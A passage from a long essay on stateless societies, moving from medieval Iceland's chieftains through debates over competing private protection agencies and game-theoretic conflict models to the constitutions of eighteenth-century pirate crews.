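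Friedman also estimated that during more than fifty years of civil war at the end of the commonwealth, Icelanders killed or executed one another at about the rate of murder and non-negligent manslaughter in the United States of his day. In the 1989 edition of his book *The Machinery of Freedom*, he based the calculation on another scholar's count of about 350 deaths in the sagas about the period. That is seven deaths a year in a population of some 70,000, or 10 per 100,000 a year.

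The arithmetic is right, and the rate would be about 12 with the 60,000 people that Gogłoza assumes. The American rate has roughly halved since then. A bigger problem is that saga writers recorded the wars of chieftains, whereas modern homicide figures cover every known killing. Nobody counted drunken stabbings between farmhands or the deaths of vagrants, so 350 is closer to a minimum. The deaths were also unevenly spread, since the battle of Haugsnes in 1246 killed roughly a hundred men in a day, which would be more than a quarter of the total.

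In Friedman's favour, he chose the worst period he could find, and modern surgery would have saved some of those who died. Historians commonly put killings in thirteenth-century England, which had a king and royal judges, at around 20 per 100,000 people a year. Friedman's estimate does suggest that the collapse was less bloody than the sagas make it seem. But it is weak evidence on whether competition restrained chieftains, because it covers the decades when competition had mostly ended. It also counts only killings, so it leaves out farmers who handed over their sheep to an armed lord and lived.

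### Who could choose a chieftain

Gogłoza's main criticism of market anarchists is that they describe Iceland as a society of free farmers and leave out most of its people. Only a man who owned or rented a farm could choose a chieftain, and a tenant also needed his own dairy herd. To take part fully in assemblies, a farmer needed a debt-free cow or its equivalent for every member of his household. An early twelfth-century chronicle gives the number of such farmers as 4,560.

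Gogłoza calls the qualified farmers a narrow elite, which seems too strong. Jakobsson thinks they were probably the great majority of farmers, though only about one in nine had to attend the Althing in a given year. Each headed a household, so if households averaged ten people, three-quarters of Icelanders lived under a qualified farmer's roof. The rest of the household did not share his rights, however, and farmhands and servants counted as followers of whichever chieftain their master had chosen.

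The main freedom of people without a farm was to change masters. They had to attach themselves to a household for a year at a time, and could make or renew the arrangement only during four days in late May. Able-bodied people who belonged to no household risked full outlawry. Farmers could drive them off, castrate them or even kill them without legal liability.

Slaves were worse off still. Settlers brought captives from raids abroad, and owners held almost absolute power over them. This kind of slavery died out, probably by the middle of the eleventh century, but debt slavery lasted as long as the commonwealth. An adult child too poor to support disabled parents had to sell himself to the nearest relative who could feed them. Debt slaves could own property, however, and claim some compensation for injuries. Women could not sit as judges, and *Eyrbyggja Saga* says that the chieftains barred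 them from prosecuting killings after one dead man's female heirs won too little in such a case.

Even a qualified farmer's choice was limited if he was a tenant, because he risked his lease by leaving the chieftain who owned his farm. Historians dispute how many farmers were in that position. Orri Vésteinsson puts the number of leased farms in the twelfth century at about 2,500 and thinks that their tenants were free only in a technical sense. Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century, and considers them fairly independent. If Vésteinsson's higher figure is right, the competition Friedman describes was mainly for the richer half of the farmers. Chieftains certainly cared most about the richest tenth.

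Some evidence suggests that farmers who could choose their chieftain benefited from it. *Viking Age Iceland* notes that chieftains displayed so few signs of rank that they are often hard to tell from ordinary farmers. *Slímusetur in Early Icelandic Law* (2023) finds that a lord's claim to lodging, a standard burden under Norwegian kings, never became a normal part of chieftains' power in Iceland. One short saga does describe a chieftain who toured a valley every spring with a large retinue and used up his poorer hosts' food.

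Gogłoza also rejects the social anarchist account of Iceland. *An Anarchist FAQ*, a long-running online reference work, emphasises the *hreppr*, a local association of at least twenty farmers that organised poor relief and perhaps insurance against fire and cattle disease. It supposes that the first settlers farmed communally and that private property later ruined them. Archaeologists have found no communal villages. From early on, longhouses were very unequal in size, typically 40 to 80 square metres but in one case 276, and there were clusters of small farms that probably depended on a nearby manor. The *hreppr* did provide poor relief, but it mainly sought to divide the burden fairly among those who paid, and only farmers could vote.

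### From fifty chieftaincies to five families

The sources are weakest for the period when competition supposedly worked best. Apart from one short chronicle of the 1120s or early 1130s, almost everything about the tenth and eleventh centuries comes from sagas and law texts that survive from the thirteenth century or later. Vésteinsson (1996), in *The Christianisation of Iceland*, thinks it unsafe to assume that the laws describe anything before the twelfth century, and suspects that some of the arrangements never existed as written. Other historians trust the sagas more. A 2018 review of Sigurðsson's *Viking Friendship* points out that the society in the sagas differs from that of the thirteenth century in consistent ways, so the saga writers were probably not just describing their own time. Byock (1985), in *Cultural Continuity, the Church, and the Concept of Independent Ages*, also disputes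 the older view that a sharp break separated the two periods.

Most of the following figures come from Sigurðsson's book on the chieftains, as summarised in a review by Palsson (2001), who calls the book's account partly conjecture. The last figure is Durrenberger's.

| Date | Who held power |
|---|---|
| 930 | 36 chieftaincies |
| About 1050 | perhaps 50 to 60 chieftaincies |
| 1118 | about 30 chieftaincies |
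| About 1220 | nine or ten domains |
| About 1250 | five ruling families |

Elsewhere Sigurðsson counts about seven chieftains after 1220. Vésteinsson doubts that there was ever a fixed number to decline from. He thinks a chieftaincy may have been only a right to representation at the Althing, and that local strongmen varied, some holding a chieftaincy and some not. But no historian disputes that a few families had taken over most of the country by 1220.

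Jakobsson dates the decisive change to the end of the twelfth century. In 1190 Gudmund Thorvaldsson, who had acquired two chieftaincies in Eyjafjord in the north, abolished the spring assembly there, saying he wanted to avoid fighting at it. The lord of neighbouring Skagafjord was his ally. In the south the three sons of Jón Loptsson divided a region among themselves, and in the west the sons of Sturla, the Sturlungs, gained control of another. They acquired chieftaincies through marriage, inheritance, pressure and attracting followers. Once one family ran a whole district, a farmer could no longer leave his lord without moving house. The lords took tolls of sheep and cheese.

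Snorri Sturluson, whom Jón had brought up, became law-speaker, a famous historian and one of the great lords. In 1218 he went to Norway and returned as a royal vassal. He had promised to settle a dispute for the king but worked mainly for himself. His nephew Sturla Sighvatsson made a similar offer to King Hákon in the 1230s and set out to conquer the island. In 1238 two other lords, Gizur Thorvaldsson and Kolbein Arnórsson, defeated and killed him. Three years later Gizur's men killed Snorri, who had disobeyed an order from the king.

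After Haugsnes only two leading rivals remained, Gizur and Sturla's brother Thord. Both were the king's retainers, and they sailed to Norway and asked him to judge between them. From 1247 no lord could hold power in Iceland for long without the king's support. The killing continued, and in 1253 enemies burned Gizur's house and killed his wife and three sons.

King Hákon still needed the farmers, who disliked paying taxes. In the early 1250s the farmers of Borgarfjord would not follow the man he had sent them. Gizur, now an earl, was reluctant even to raise the subject of tax, because farmers were his main supporters. Hákon then won over a rival lord to put pressure on Gizur. The north, the west and part of the south submitted in 1262, more of the south in 1263 and the east in 1264.

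### What ended the competition

Sigurðsson attributes the concentration of power to the rivalry itself. Farmers wanted a protector who won disputes, so each victory brought a chieftain honour and, with it, more followers, who made the next victory easier. In *Friendship between Chieftains* (2017) he adds that alliances among chieftains were decisive throughout. On this account, the freedom to leave, which Friedman regards as the check on chieftains, also helped the strongest of them to grow, because farmers, unlike customers choosing a shopkeeper, had reason to prefer the one best able to ruin the others.

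Durrenberger traces the chieftains' pursuit of power to land. Without a state, he says, people owned what they could hold by force. While slaves did the work, large estates brought little profit, because slaves ate nearly as much as they produced. From about the year 1000, landless people began to hire themselves out or rent plots, so landowners could make more money from more land. Claims to land conflicted more often, and every chieftain needed overwhelming force to defend his own. Because the island had no spare land, he could gain that force only at other chieftains' expense. Farmers had to back a chieftain or lose their farms, until backing one became as risky as backing none.

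This is close to what Pettit predicts for people without a state. It is a problem for Kinna and Prichard, who blame state-enforced ownership, because Icelandic landowners grew rich while enforcing their ownership themselves. Durrenberger's dating is less certain, since archaeologists think that dependent farms go back to the settlement of Iceland. His claim that a balance of power was impossible also makes it hard to explain why the balance took another two centuries to fail.

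The church may explain the timing. In 1096 or 1097 the Althing adopted a tithe, Iceland's first real tax, which took proportionately less from the rich. A quarter of it went to the poor. Landowners who had built churches on their farms commonly managed the shares for the building and the priest. Market anarchists such as Roderick Long emphasize this because it gave chieftains an income that they kept even if every follower left them. Jakobsson also stresses the church's example of governing territory. In 1143 almost half the chieftains were priests. When the archbishop banned priests from holding chieftaincies in 1190, several rival families in the west chose the church, and the Sturlungs took their place.

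Foreign intervention came too late to have caused the concentration of power. Norway had its own wars over the throne until 1240, and by the time its king took an active interest in Iceland, only about seven chieftains were left. But he decided how the contest ended, because each chieftain sought his backing against the others, and royal retainers had to accept his judgment in disputes with one another.

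Whether rivalry or the church better explains the concentration of power depends largely on how far one trusts the early figures. If the number of chieftaincies fell by nearly half between about 1050 and 1118, most of that decline came before the tithe could have had much effect, and competition among chieftains was already eliminating competitors. If the early figures are guesswork, concentration becomes visible only in the late twelfth century, after two or three generations of tithes, and the church looks much more important. Rivalry must be part of the explanation either way, because the tithe gave chieftains wealth but the laws did nothing to stop them from buying one another out. *Laws and Flaws in the Constitution of the Icelandic Freestate* likewise argues that the system's contradictions dated from the settlement and became fatal only as internal and external pressures grew.

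Vésteinsson objects to calling any of this a collapse. In his view, people were slowly building more permanent government, and in the 1260s they gained an executive, a new judicial system and the means to keep the peace. The fighting did stop, but Sigurðsson notes that the leading families, now royal officials, no longer needed farmers' support. They gradually stopped courting followers with feasts and gifts, and began prosecuting men they had once been bound to defend.

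## Competing protection agencies: the market anarchist proposal

The two best-known plans for a modern society without a state appeared in the United States in 1973, in Murray Rothbard's *For a New Liberty* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*. In both, people buy protection much as they buy insurance. A client pays a regular fee to an agency that guards his property, looks for whoever robs him and takes his side in disputes with other agencies' clients. Private courts charge for their judgments and depend on a reputation for fairness. Iceland's chieftains eventually took over one another's chieftaincies, so defenders of these plans need a reason to think that armed firms would not do the same.

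### A stolen television

Friedman explains the idea with a story. A man comes home to find his television missing and calls his protection agency, Tannahelp. Its camera in his living room photographed Joe Bock carrying the set out. Tannahelp's agent asks Joe for the set and ten dollars for the trouble, but Joe says he has never seen it. The agent warns him that six large men will collect it in the morning. Joe answers that he has an agency too, Dawn Defense, and that its contract obliges it to keep them out of his house.

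Both firms could send men, but guards want more pay for dangerous work, so a firm that fights must raise its prices, and a new company is ready to undercut them both. Tannahelp's agent instead calls Dawn Defense and suggests a reputable arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp will compensate him and Dawn Defense. If the arbitrator finds against Joe, Dawn Defense will let Tannahelp collect the television set, because it never promised to protect other people's property.

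Friedman calls this a makeshift arrangement. Established agencies would foresee such quarrels and sign contracts naming the court that would settle any dispute between their clients. Each pair of agencies could pick a different court, so a man might live under slightly different theft laws with different neighbours.

The agencies would also bargain over the content of the law. Suppose one agency's clients want murderers executed and another's do not. Each firm works out how much its clients would pay to get their way, and the firm whose clients would pay more compensates the other for accepting its preferred court. Rothbard disliked leaving so much to bargaining. He wanted all courts to apply a common code forbidding aggression against people and their property, and he proposed that a case should end once any two courts had agreed on a verdict. His version protects an unpopular client better,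 provided the courts stick to the code, but it doesn't explain why they would if their customers wanted something else.

### One monopoly or many rivals

Rothbard thought that only this kind of competition supplied real checks and balances. If the "Prudential Police Agency" began to extort money, its victims could hire the "Mutual" or the "Equitable" to defend them and press charges. He considered the state's checks phoney because they were all "in the hands of one monopoly government". Kenneth Silber reproduces the passage below his own attack on the idea, *Anarchism's Oppressions* (Splice Today, 2020).

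In *Market Anarchism as Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Roderick Long argues for competing agencies from a principle that republicans accept, that nobody should judge his own case. A citizen with a grievance against the state has to take it to the state's own courts, which Long compares to asking IBM's legal division to rule on a complaint about its marketing division. Competing agencies can correct one another without a final authority above them, and Long thinks none is needed.

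The IBM comparison is unfair to judges with life tenure, such as the two Trump appointees who voted against his tariffs. Long is more convincing when he says that the American branches, despite their squabbles, have shared enough interests to help one another enlarge the central government.

His better argument, close to Weingast's account of a self-enforcing constitution, is that constitutional limits exist only as long as officials and citizens keep behaving in certain ways. Andrew Jackson went ahead with removing the Cherokee after the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, and no higher body made him stop. Congress can propose constitutional amendments to override the Court, and presidents can appoint new judges. Disputes between branches still usually end peacefully, because the people involved have reasons to settle them. So a critic can't dismiss market anarchism merely because it has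 no final arbiter.

The argument doesn't settle which set of incentives works better. Long argues that politicians who start a war can make taxpayers fund it and conscripts fight it, whereas an agency that fights instead of going to arbitration must charge higher premiums. It will then lose clients, who could change agency as easily as they change telephone company. This assumes that the agency depends on its clients' fees. Once an agency lives on plunder, it doesn't need satisfied clients, and the people it plunders aren't clients who could leave.

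Long also holds that a field stays competitive as long as new firms may enter it, even if only one firm currently operates there. This is reasonable for businesses like shoe shops, but a new protection firm has to recruit and arm itself within reach of an existing firm that wants to keep it out.

### Nozick's dominant agency

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick accepted most of the market anarchists' premises but argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that they lead back to a state. The value of protection is relative, because a competent agency is of little use to a customer whose opponent has a stronger one. Nozick describes three possible outcomes when two agencies fight. If one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins close to its own base, people move or change agencies until each district has a single protector. If the two are evenly matched and tire of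 fighting, they agree to obey a common court, and Nozick counts everyone under that court as belonging to one system.

Some people would stay outside the dominant agency and enforce their rights in their own way. Nozick lets the agency stop them from using methods it considers unreliable against its clients, provided it compensates them with protection. The result closely resembles a small state, although nobody intended to found one, and he thinks it could arise without violating anyone's rights. He meant this as a defence of a minimal state.

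Rothbard replied in 1977 that no actual state had arisen this way, and that agencies which share an appeal court remain separate firms, free to disagree over prices and service. Roy Childs, another American libertarian, argued the same year that Nozick's state would be unstable because it would have to pay to protect the outsiders. A new agency that copied its trusted procedures without that expense could charge less, and the dominant agency would have no grounds for banning it.

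Friedman conceded that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might conspire. But he guessed that the number would be closer to ten thousand than to three, and with ten thousand, the clients of any group that began to behave like a government could hire someone else to protect them from it.

Iceland counts against Friedman, since farmers flocked to the chieftains best able to ruin others. But chieftains tested their strength in public every summer. If agencies nearly always arbitrate, clients may have little idea which of them would win a fight, and Nozick's spiral would proceed slowly or not at all. How often agencies fight therefore matters a good deal, and Nozick and Friedman could only guess at it.

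### The network that keeps the peace

Tyler Cowen, an American economist, argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that competing protection agencies could become a government even if they kept the peace. He reasoned that clients will want an agency whose claims other agencies honour, so the agencies will form a network with agreed procedures for arbitration. To enforce verdicts, members will refuse to deal with any firm that ignores one. A firm shut out of the network has almost nothing to sell, because its clients can't pursue a claim against anyone without a fight. But the members could also shut out a firm just for charging less. The network would then set the price of protection and decide who may supply it, which would make it a government in all but name. Cowen thought that agencies too divided to do this would also be too divided to keep the peace.

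Friedman answered in 1994 that agencies do not need such a network. Tannahelp needs an agreement with Dawn Defense and every other agency whose clients its own clients meet, but each agreement can be a separate contract between two firms, which leaves no common body for a cartel to take over. A contract between every pair would mean 45 contracts for ten agencies and almost 50 million for the ten thousand that Friedman hoped for. Most agencies would be local and would need far fewer, but firms would still have reason to replace many separate contracts with a standard one, and whoever drafts it is in much the position that Cowen feared.

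Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham, also economists, gave a more thorough reply in 2003. They argued that keeping the peace and fixing prices require different kinds of cooperation, so agencies could manage one and fail at the other. The invented payoffs below illustrate why. Cooperating in a dispute means arbitrating, and cooperating on prices means charging the high price the agencies have agreed on.

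| This agency | Its rival | Payoff in a dispute | Payoff on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Breaks ranks | Cooperates | 2 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Breaks ranks | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks ranks | Breaks ranks | 1 | 2 |

An agency that expects its rival to arbitrate does best to arbitrate too, since arbitrating yields a payoff of 4 and attacking yields 2. Peace is therefore self-sustaining once it has started. Undercutting on price, however, is more profitable whatever the rival does, so each cartel member is tempted to cheat and the cartel tends to collapse.

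Cowen's defenders can point out that agencies meet more than once. If the others punish an undercutter with a price war, it gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so cheating is unprofitable if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If they instead expel it from the arbitration network and its payoff falls to 1, it loses 3 in every later round, and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The power to expel therefore makes a price cartel easier to hold together, as Cowen said.

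It is less certain that the others would go through with the expulsion, because each member loses business by refusing to deal with a low-priced, well-behaved competitor and would rather leave the job to somebody else. Credit card networks suggest that both sides have a point. Banks accept one another's cards while competing hard for cardholders, but American shops have spent two decades suing the networks over fees that apply across the member banks. Unlike a card network, a protection network can disguise its motives by accusing the undercutter of sheltering criminals. Clients would have to judge the accusation using information that came mostly from the accusers.

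### Who can afford the law

Social anarchists reject this arrangement because they think it would hand the law to the rich. *An Anarchist FAQ* calls the proposed agencies private states for property owners. Courts that compete for business will have reason to favor whoever brings the most, and an employer with a thousand workers brings far more than any one of them. An employer could also require workers, as a condition of the job, to take disputes to a court he has chosen.

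Something like this already happens in the United States, where many firms require employees to take complaints to private arbitration. Alexander Colvin, who studies labour relations, reported in 2011 that employees won less often when the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator in earlier cases. This doesn't prove bias, because firms that arbitrate often may have better lawyers or settle their weak cases. Market anarchists can add that the state's courts uphold the requirement to arbitrate.

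Companies were already using private force in labour disputes in the nineteenth century. In 1892 the Carnegie steel company locked its workers out at Homestead, Pennsylvania, and hired some 300 men from the Pinkerton detective agency to retake the plant. About ten people died in a day of fighting, and the Pinkertons surrendered. The governor then sent several thousand militiamen, and the company reopened with new workers under their protection. A market anarchist can point out that the private agency lost and the state won, but the workers faced a company that could call on both.

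Friedman answers the worry about rich criminals by arguing that a burglary usually costs the victim more than the burglar gains, so victims will outbid burglars for the services of agencies and courts. This argument works well enough between people with similar incomes. But what people will pay depends on what they have, so a landlord could easily outbid tenants for a rule that mattered more to them than to him.

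Long agrees that wealth would be dangerous in a market anarchist society but argues that government makes the danger worse. He reasons that officials spend other people's money, so a donation of a few thousand dollars can win a public contract worth millions, while a thousand-dollar bribe to a private owner buys only a thousand dollars' worth of favours. He suggests that the poor could turn to charities that already provide legal help, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, or sell their claims to somebody stronger, as Icelanders did.

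By republican standards this is a weak answer, since a poor man who relies on a charity depends on its staff's choice of cases. Long would respond that state welfare also depends on the goodwill of others, namely voters and officials, and that writing an entitlement into law does not ensure that people receive it. That is true, but a claimant with a statutory right can at least sue.

Land ownership creates a problem that people can't solve by switching protection agencies. According to Silber, Rothbard held that a man whose neighbours own all the land around him and won't let him cross it is himself to blame for not negotiating a right of way. Silber also asked Todd Seavey, another market anarchist, whether the owner of a private street could confine the residents to their houses during an epidemic. Seavey granted that he could, but expected private rules to be more sensible than the government's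 lockdowns. The residents could complain to any agency, but under the market anarchists' own property rules, each agency would have to uphold the owner's claim to the street.

### When fighting pays

Economists have been studying anarchy since the 1970s, as Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, relate, and some have tried to work out when armed rivals stay in balance with nobody above them. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, imagines contestants who each divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them. The outcome of a fight depends on how much each side spends on it. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out the usual formula for two sides:

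p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

Here G₁ and G₂ are the amounts the two sides spend on fighting, and p₁ is the first side's chance of winning or, if they divide the prize peacefully, its share. The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. When m is low, spending more than your opponent helps only a little. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

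Hirshleifer found that a balance lasts only if m is low enough and everyone's income stays high enough to survive on. To see why m must be low, suppose the winners of each round use their gains to arm for the next. One agency starts with four times the resources of another, and both always spend the same fraction on fighting.

| m | Ratio after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
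| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 65,536 to 1 |

With m below 1 the agencies drift back towards equality, and with m above 1 the stronger one soon has nearly everything.

The second condition can fail before m reaches 1. If the two sides spend fractions f₁ and f₂ of their resources on fighting, their shares settle where p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂) raised to the power m/(1 − m). The first side chooses f₁ to maximize (1 − f₁)p₁, the share of total resources it has left for production, and the second side does the same. If they are otherwise alike, each spends m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting. This fraction is a third when m is 0.5, two-thirds when m is 0.8, and close to 1 as m approaches 1. If each side needs a quarter of the total resources left after fighting to survive, the balance fails once m passes two-thirds.

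Technology therefore matters at least as much as contracts for protection agencies. Good locks and cheap weapons that let a small firm hurt a large one keep m low, as poisoned arrows did among the Hadza. Aircraft and mass surveillance probably raise m, and nobody in the market can control that.

Agencies in this world would still have good reasons to settle. Suppose 100 units are in dispute, one side has a 60% chance of winning, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. Fighting is worth 48 to the stronger side and 32 to the weaker, so both do better with a peaceful split of 60 to 40. This is why Friedman's agencies telephone each other instead of fighting, and Skaperdas lists more reasons to settle, such as dislike of risk. But the terms of the settlement depend on each side's strength. If a court awarded the weaker side 90, the stronger would get 10, when it could expect 48 from a fight. Unless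 clients punish the stronger agency for defying the verdict, courts will learn not to give such verdicts.

Skaperdas's version also challenges the expectation that peaceful and productive firms will prevail. A more productive side gives up more goods for each gun. When m is 1, a side four times as productive as its opponent acquires half as many guns and gets a third of the total goods. He warns against taking this literally, since the result changes with other assumptions and productive societies have often been strong ones.

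Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objected that Hirshleifer had ruled out peaceful anarchy by definition. Hirshleifer wrote that without a superior authority nobody could enforce a peaceful agreement. Dowd replied that private arbitrators can hold a bond that the loser forfeits, or get others to shun him. His examples include medieval merchants, who had their own courts. One trader, John of Homing, sold herring mixed with rotten fish and sticklebacks, and made up the loss because otherwise no merchant would have dealt with him again. Long relies on the same history, which may be weaker evidence than he and Dowd suppose. The legal historian Emily Kadens argued in 2012 that there was no single body of merchant law, and many of the courts at fairs belonged to a lord or a town.

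Dowd's other main example is the American West, where vigilance committees tried and punished offenders. San Francisco's committee of 1856 enrolled several thousand men, hanged four people and forced others to leave the city. Its leaders then founded a political party that ran the city government for about ten years. This outcome is closer to Nozick's account than to Dowd's.

Even among models of conflict, Hirshleifer's result depends heavily on the assumptions. He treats every group as a single person. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, lets members leave the fighting to others and finds that the balance survives even when m is above 1, though it becomes easier to upset as m rises. Papazyan (2026) models large societies in which families build up power over generations and use it to win conflicts over resources, and finds that unchecked competition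 nearly always leaves power with a few.

### Three agencies and a fourth

Hirshleifer's contestants never form alliances against one another. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models contestants who can. Each person or group has a fixed strength, and any set with more than half the total can permanently eliminate the rest without loss to itself. Nobody can make a binding promise, so allies may later eliminate one another, and everyone thinks ahead. Each wants above all to survive and, secondly, to hold as large a share of the remaining strength as possible.

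Three protection agencies can restrain one another through self-interest alone. Suppose their strengths are 3, 4 and 5, and winning a fight takes more than half of the total strength. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining strength and would remove its partner. If 4 and 5 removed 3, for example, the 5 would then remove the 4. The weaker partner in every pair can see that it would be next, so it refuses, and all three survive.

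If a fourth agency with a strength of 10 joins, the total is 22, and the agencies with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 together have 12, which is more than half. They can eliminate the newcomer without fearing each other afterward, because they already know that the three of them are stable. The newcomer has less than half the total strength, so it needs allies to survive. But it would have more than half the strength of any alliance with one or two of the others, so it could then eliminate its partners, and they have reason to refuse.

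If the agency with strength 5 in the original trio grows to 8 while the others stay the same, it has more than half of the total of 15 and can eliminate both of them and rule alone. At 7, it would have matched the other two combined, and all three would have survived. A single successful year could take an agency past half of the total.

This model gives little support to Friedman's hope that a large number of agencies would be safe. When strengths are close but not identical, three agencies form a stable group. Four do not, because three of them can always remove the fourth and remain stable. Groups of five and six are also unstable, and the next stable sizes are 7, 15 and 31. With ten thousand agencies of nearly equal strength, 8,191 could safely join forces and destroy the other 1,809. We shouldn't expect real firms to make this calculation, but the model shows that having many rivals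 is no protection in itself if some of them can see that a smaller group would be stable.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The larger side always wins, equivalent to a very large m in Hirshleifer's formula, and loses nothing in the fight. If attackers expected heavy losses, as Friedman assumes, many of these eliminations would not be worthwhile. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strength and that no newcomers appear. It leaves out courts, any law that agencies might follow out of conviction, and the people the agencies are supposed to protect.

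Letting clients switch agencies changes the results, though not always for the better. Suppose that the agencies with strengths 4 and 5 destroy the one with strength 3, and its clients and guards move to the survivors, two units to the 4 and one to the 5. Each survivor now has 6, so neither can remove the other, and both are stronger than before. The balance that protected the weakest agency is gone. In the trio of 3, 4 and 8, however, the 8 loses its majority if a single unit of its strength moves to its rivals, who would then have 8 against its 7. Exit could restrain the 8, as Long hopes, but its guards and clients would have to leave before it attacked, when many of them might expect to share in what it took.

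## Pirate ships and Occupy camps: constitutions without a state

Nobody has run a society on Friedman's protection agencies, so the arguments about them rest on models and distant precedents like Iceland. But small groups have written constitutions and divided power among their officers with no state to enforce the result. Pirate crews did this in the early eighteenth century, when Atlantic governments wanted to hang them, and protesters did it in 2011 in camps in New York, Oakland, London and hundreds of other cities. Crews lived by robbery and camps by donations, so neither had to organise farms or schools. But both left records of how people who distrust bosses appoint officers.

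### The captain and the quartermaster

Most pirates had been merchant sailors, and several said that brutal captains had driven them to piracy. A merchant captain decided his sailors' tasks, food and wages, and the law let him beat them as he saw fit. Even a mild captain had these powers, and his sailors could not leave while at sea.

The American economist Peter Leeson argued in 2007 that pirates restrained power-seekers without a state by using elections, divided offices and written rules. His book *The Invisible Hook* (2009) returns to the subject. In any year between 1716 and 1722, one or two thousand pirates hunted merchant ships in the Atlantic, the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean. An average crew had about 80 men, and the largest had several hundred.

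The crew elected its captain and could vote him out for any reason. He had complete command while the ship was chasing, fighting or running away. The rest of the time the quartermaster, whom the crew also elected, had more authority. He handed out the food, divided the loot, settled quarrels and punished men who broke the rules. William Snelgrave, a slave trader whom pirates captured off West Africa in 1719, wrote that the quartermaster "often controuls the Captain's Orders". The commander in battle therefore did not hold the powers that merchant captains had most often abused.

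In November 1718 the pirate captain Charles Vane refused to attack a French warship, although most of his men wanted to. They obeyed, because the captain had the final say during a chase. The next day they voted him out for cowardice and gave his post to the quartermaster, Jack Rackam. Vane left in a small sloop with the minority who had supported him. Some seventy years later Madison proposed that the ambition of one officeholder should check another's, and Vane's removal shows how this could happen on a ship. A quartermaster who might replace his captain had reason to notice the captain's mistakes, and the crew had a successor ready.

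Benjamin Hornigold lost his captaincy because he would not rob English ships. Christopher Moody's crew disliked his conduct and put him and twelve of his supporters in an open boat, and nobody heard of them again.

Crews also wrote down their rules, which they called articles. The ten articles that Edward Low's crew used in about 1723 forbade men to strike or cheat one another, get drunk in battle, or keep back valuable loot for more than a day. A man who lost a limb in a fight received 600 pieces of eight and could stay aboard as long as he liked. Leeson points out that such articles also limited the quartermaster, because the crew had agreed in advance what he could punish.

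These rules did not limit the crew in the same way. For most offences, Low's articles set the penalty at whatever the captain and "Majority of the Company shall think fit". An unpopular man accused of cheating therefore depended on his shipmates' mood, a small-scale case of Dowding's coalition problem.

### Who owned the ship

Articles also fixed everyone's share of the loot. The table compares three crews with merchant ships in peacetime, taking an ordinary sailor's pay as 1.

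| Position | Low's crew | Roberts's crew | Phillips's crew | Merchant ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 to 5 |
| Master (navigator) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | – |
| Ordinary sailor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leeson doubts that pirates cared about equality, and thinks each would have taken ten shares if he could. He thinks flat pay prevented quarrels that no outside court could settle, and helped the crew agree on when to stop. With unequal pay, a few men would have made their fortunes early and wanted to go home while the rest still needed another prize.

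The deeper difference between merchant and pirate ships was ownership. A merchant ship usually belonged to about a dozen investors who stayed on land. They could not see whether the sailors were working, stealing cargo or planning to run off with the vessel, so they needed a captain who would control the crew for them. Sailors with the power to dismiss him might have chosen someone more lenient at the investors' expense. Pirates had stolen their ship and owned it jointly, so they bore the losses themselves if they elected a bad captain, and they could divide a captain's powers without asking anyone ashore.

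Whalers, like pirates, worked for shares of the proceeds, but their officers received far larger shares than the men, and absent owners took a big cut. Paying people in shares evidently did not produce equality when somebody else owned the ship.

Anarchists of both kinds can use this. Social anarchists can say that the boss's power disappeared along with the absent owner, which supports Kinna and Prichard's complaint that republicans take private ownership for granted. Leeson has used the pirates to argue for a different sort of anarchy. In a 2007 essay for the libertarian online magazine Cato Unbound, he cited pirate constitutions, credit arrangements among African bandit traders, and living conditions in Somalia after its state collapsed as evidence that people can manage without government.

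But the crews escaped the power of investors only because they stole the ships that investors would otherwise have provided. Honest sailors who wanted to own a ship together would have had to borrow the money, and the lenders would have wanted some say in how they ran it. The pirate case shows that shared ownership and elected officers fit well together, but not how people without a ship could get one lawfully.

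### Thin sources and absent voices

Much of what historians know about pirate articles comes from *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), by an unidentified writer who called himself Captain Charles Johnson. Specialists consider him well informed, but he described a pirate utopia called Libertalia that almost certainly never existed. He attributed the articles quoted above to George Lowther, who sailed for a time with Low, but a 1723 Boston newspaper attributed them to Low. The crew of Bartholomew Roberts, the most successful pirate of the period, threw the signed original of their articles overboard before the navy captured them, so Johnson printed only what he could learn of its contents.

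Some witnesses had motives of their own. Stede Bonnet's boatswain testified that the quartermaster had more power than Bonnet did, at a trial in which Bonnet was trying to escape execution by blaming his crew. Snelgrave and another captive, the merchant captain Richard Hawkins, had less reason to flatter pirate captains or excuse them, and they describe the same division of authority. Together, these accounts are good evidence that several crews divided authority this way, but they don't show how many did, or how often a captain got what he wanted by frightening people.

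Blackbeard seems to have escaped these checks. Johnson reports that Blackbeard shot his mate, Israel Hands, through the knee during a friendly drink, and explained that his men would forget who he was if he did not kill one of them now and then. In 1718 he ran his largest ship aground, stranded some of his men on a sandbank and sailed off with the loot and a smaller company. The checks failed because he had a few dozen loyal men and no longer needed the votes of the rest.

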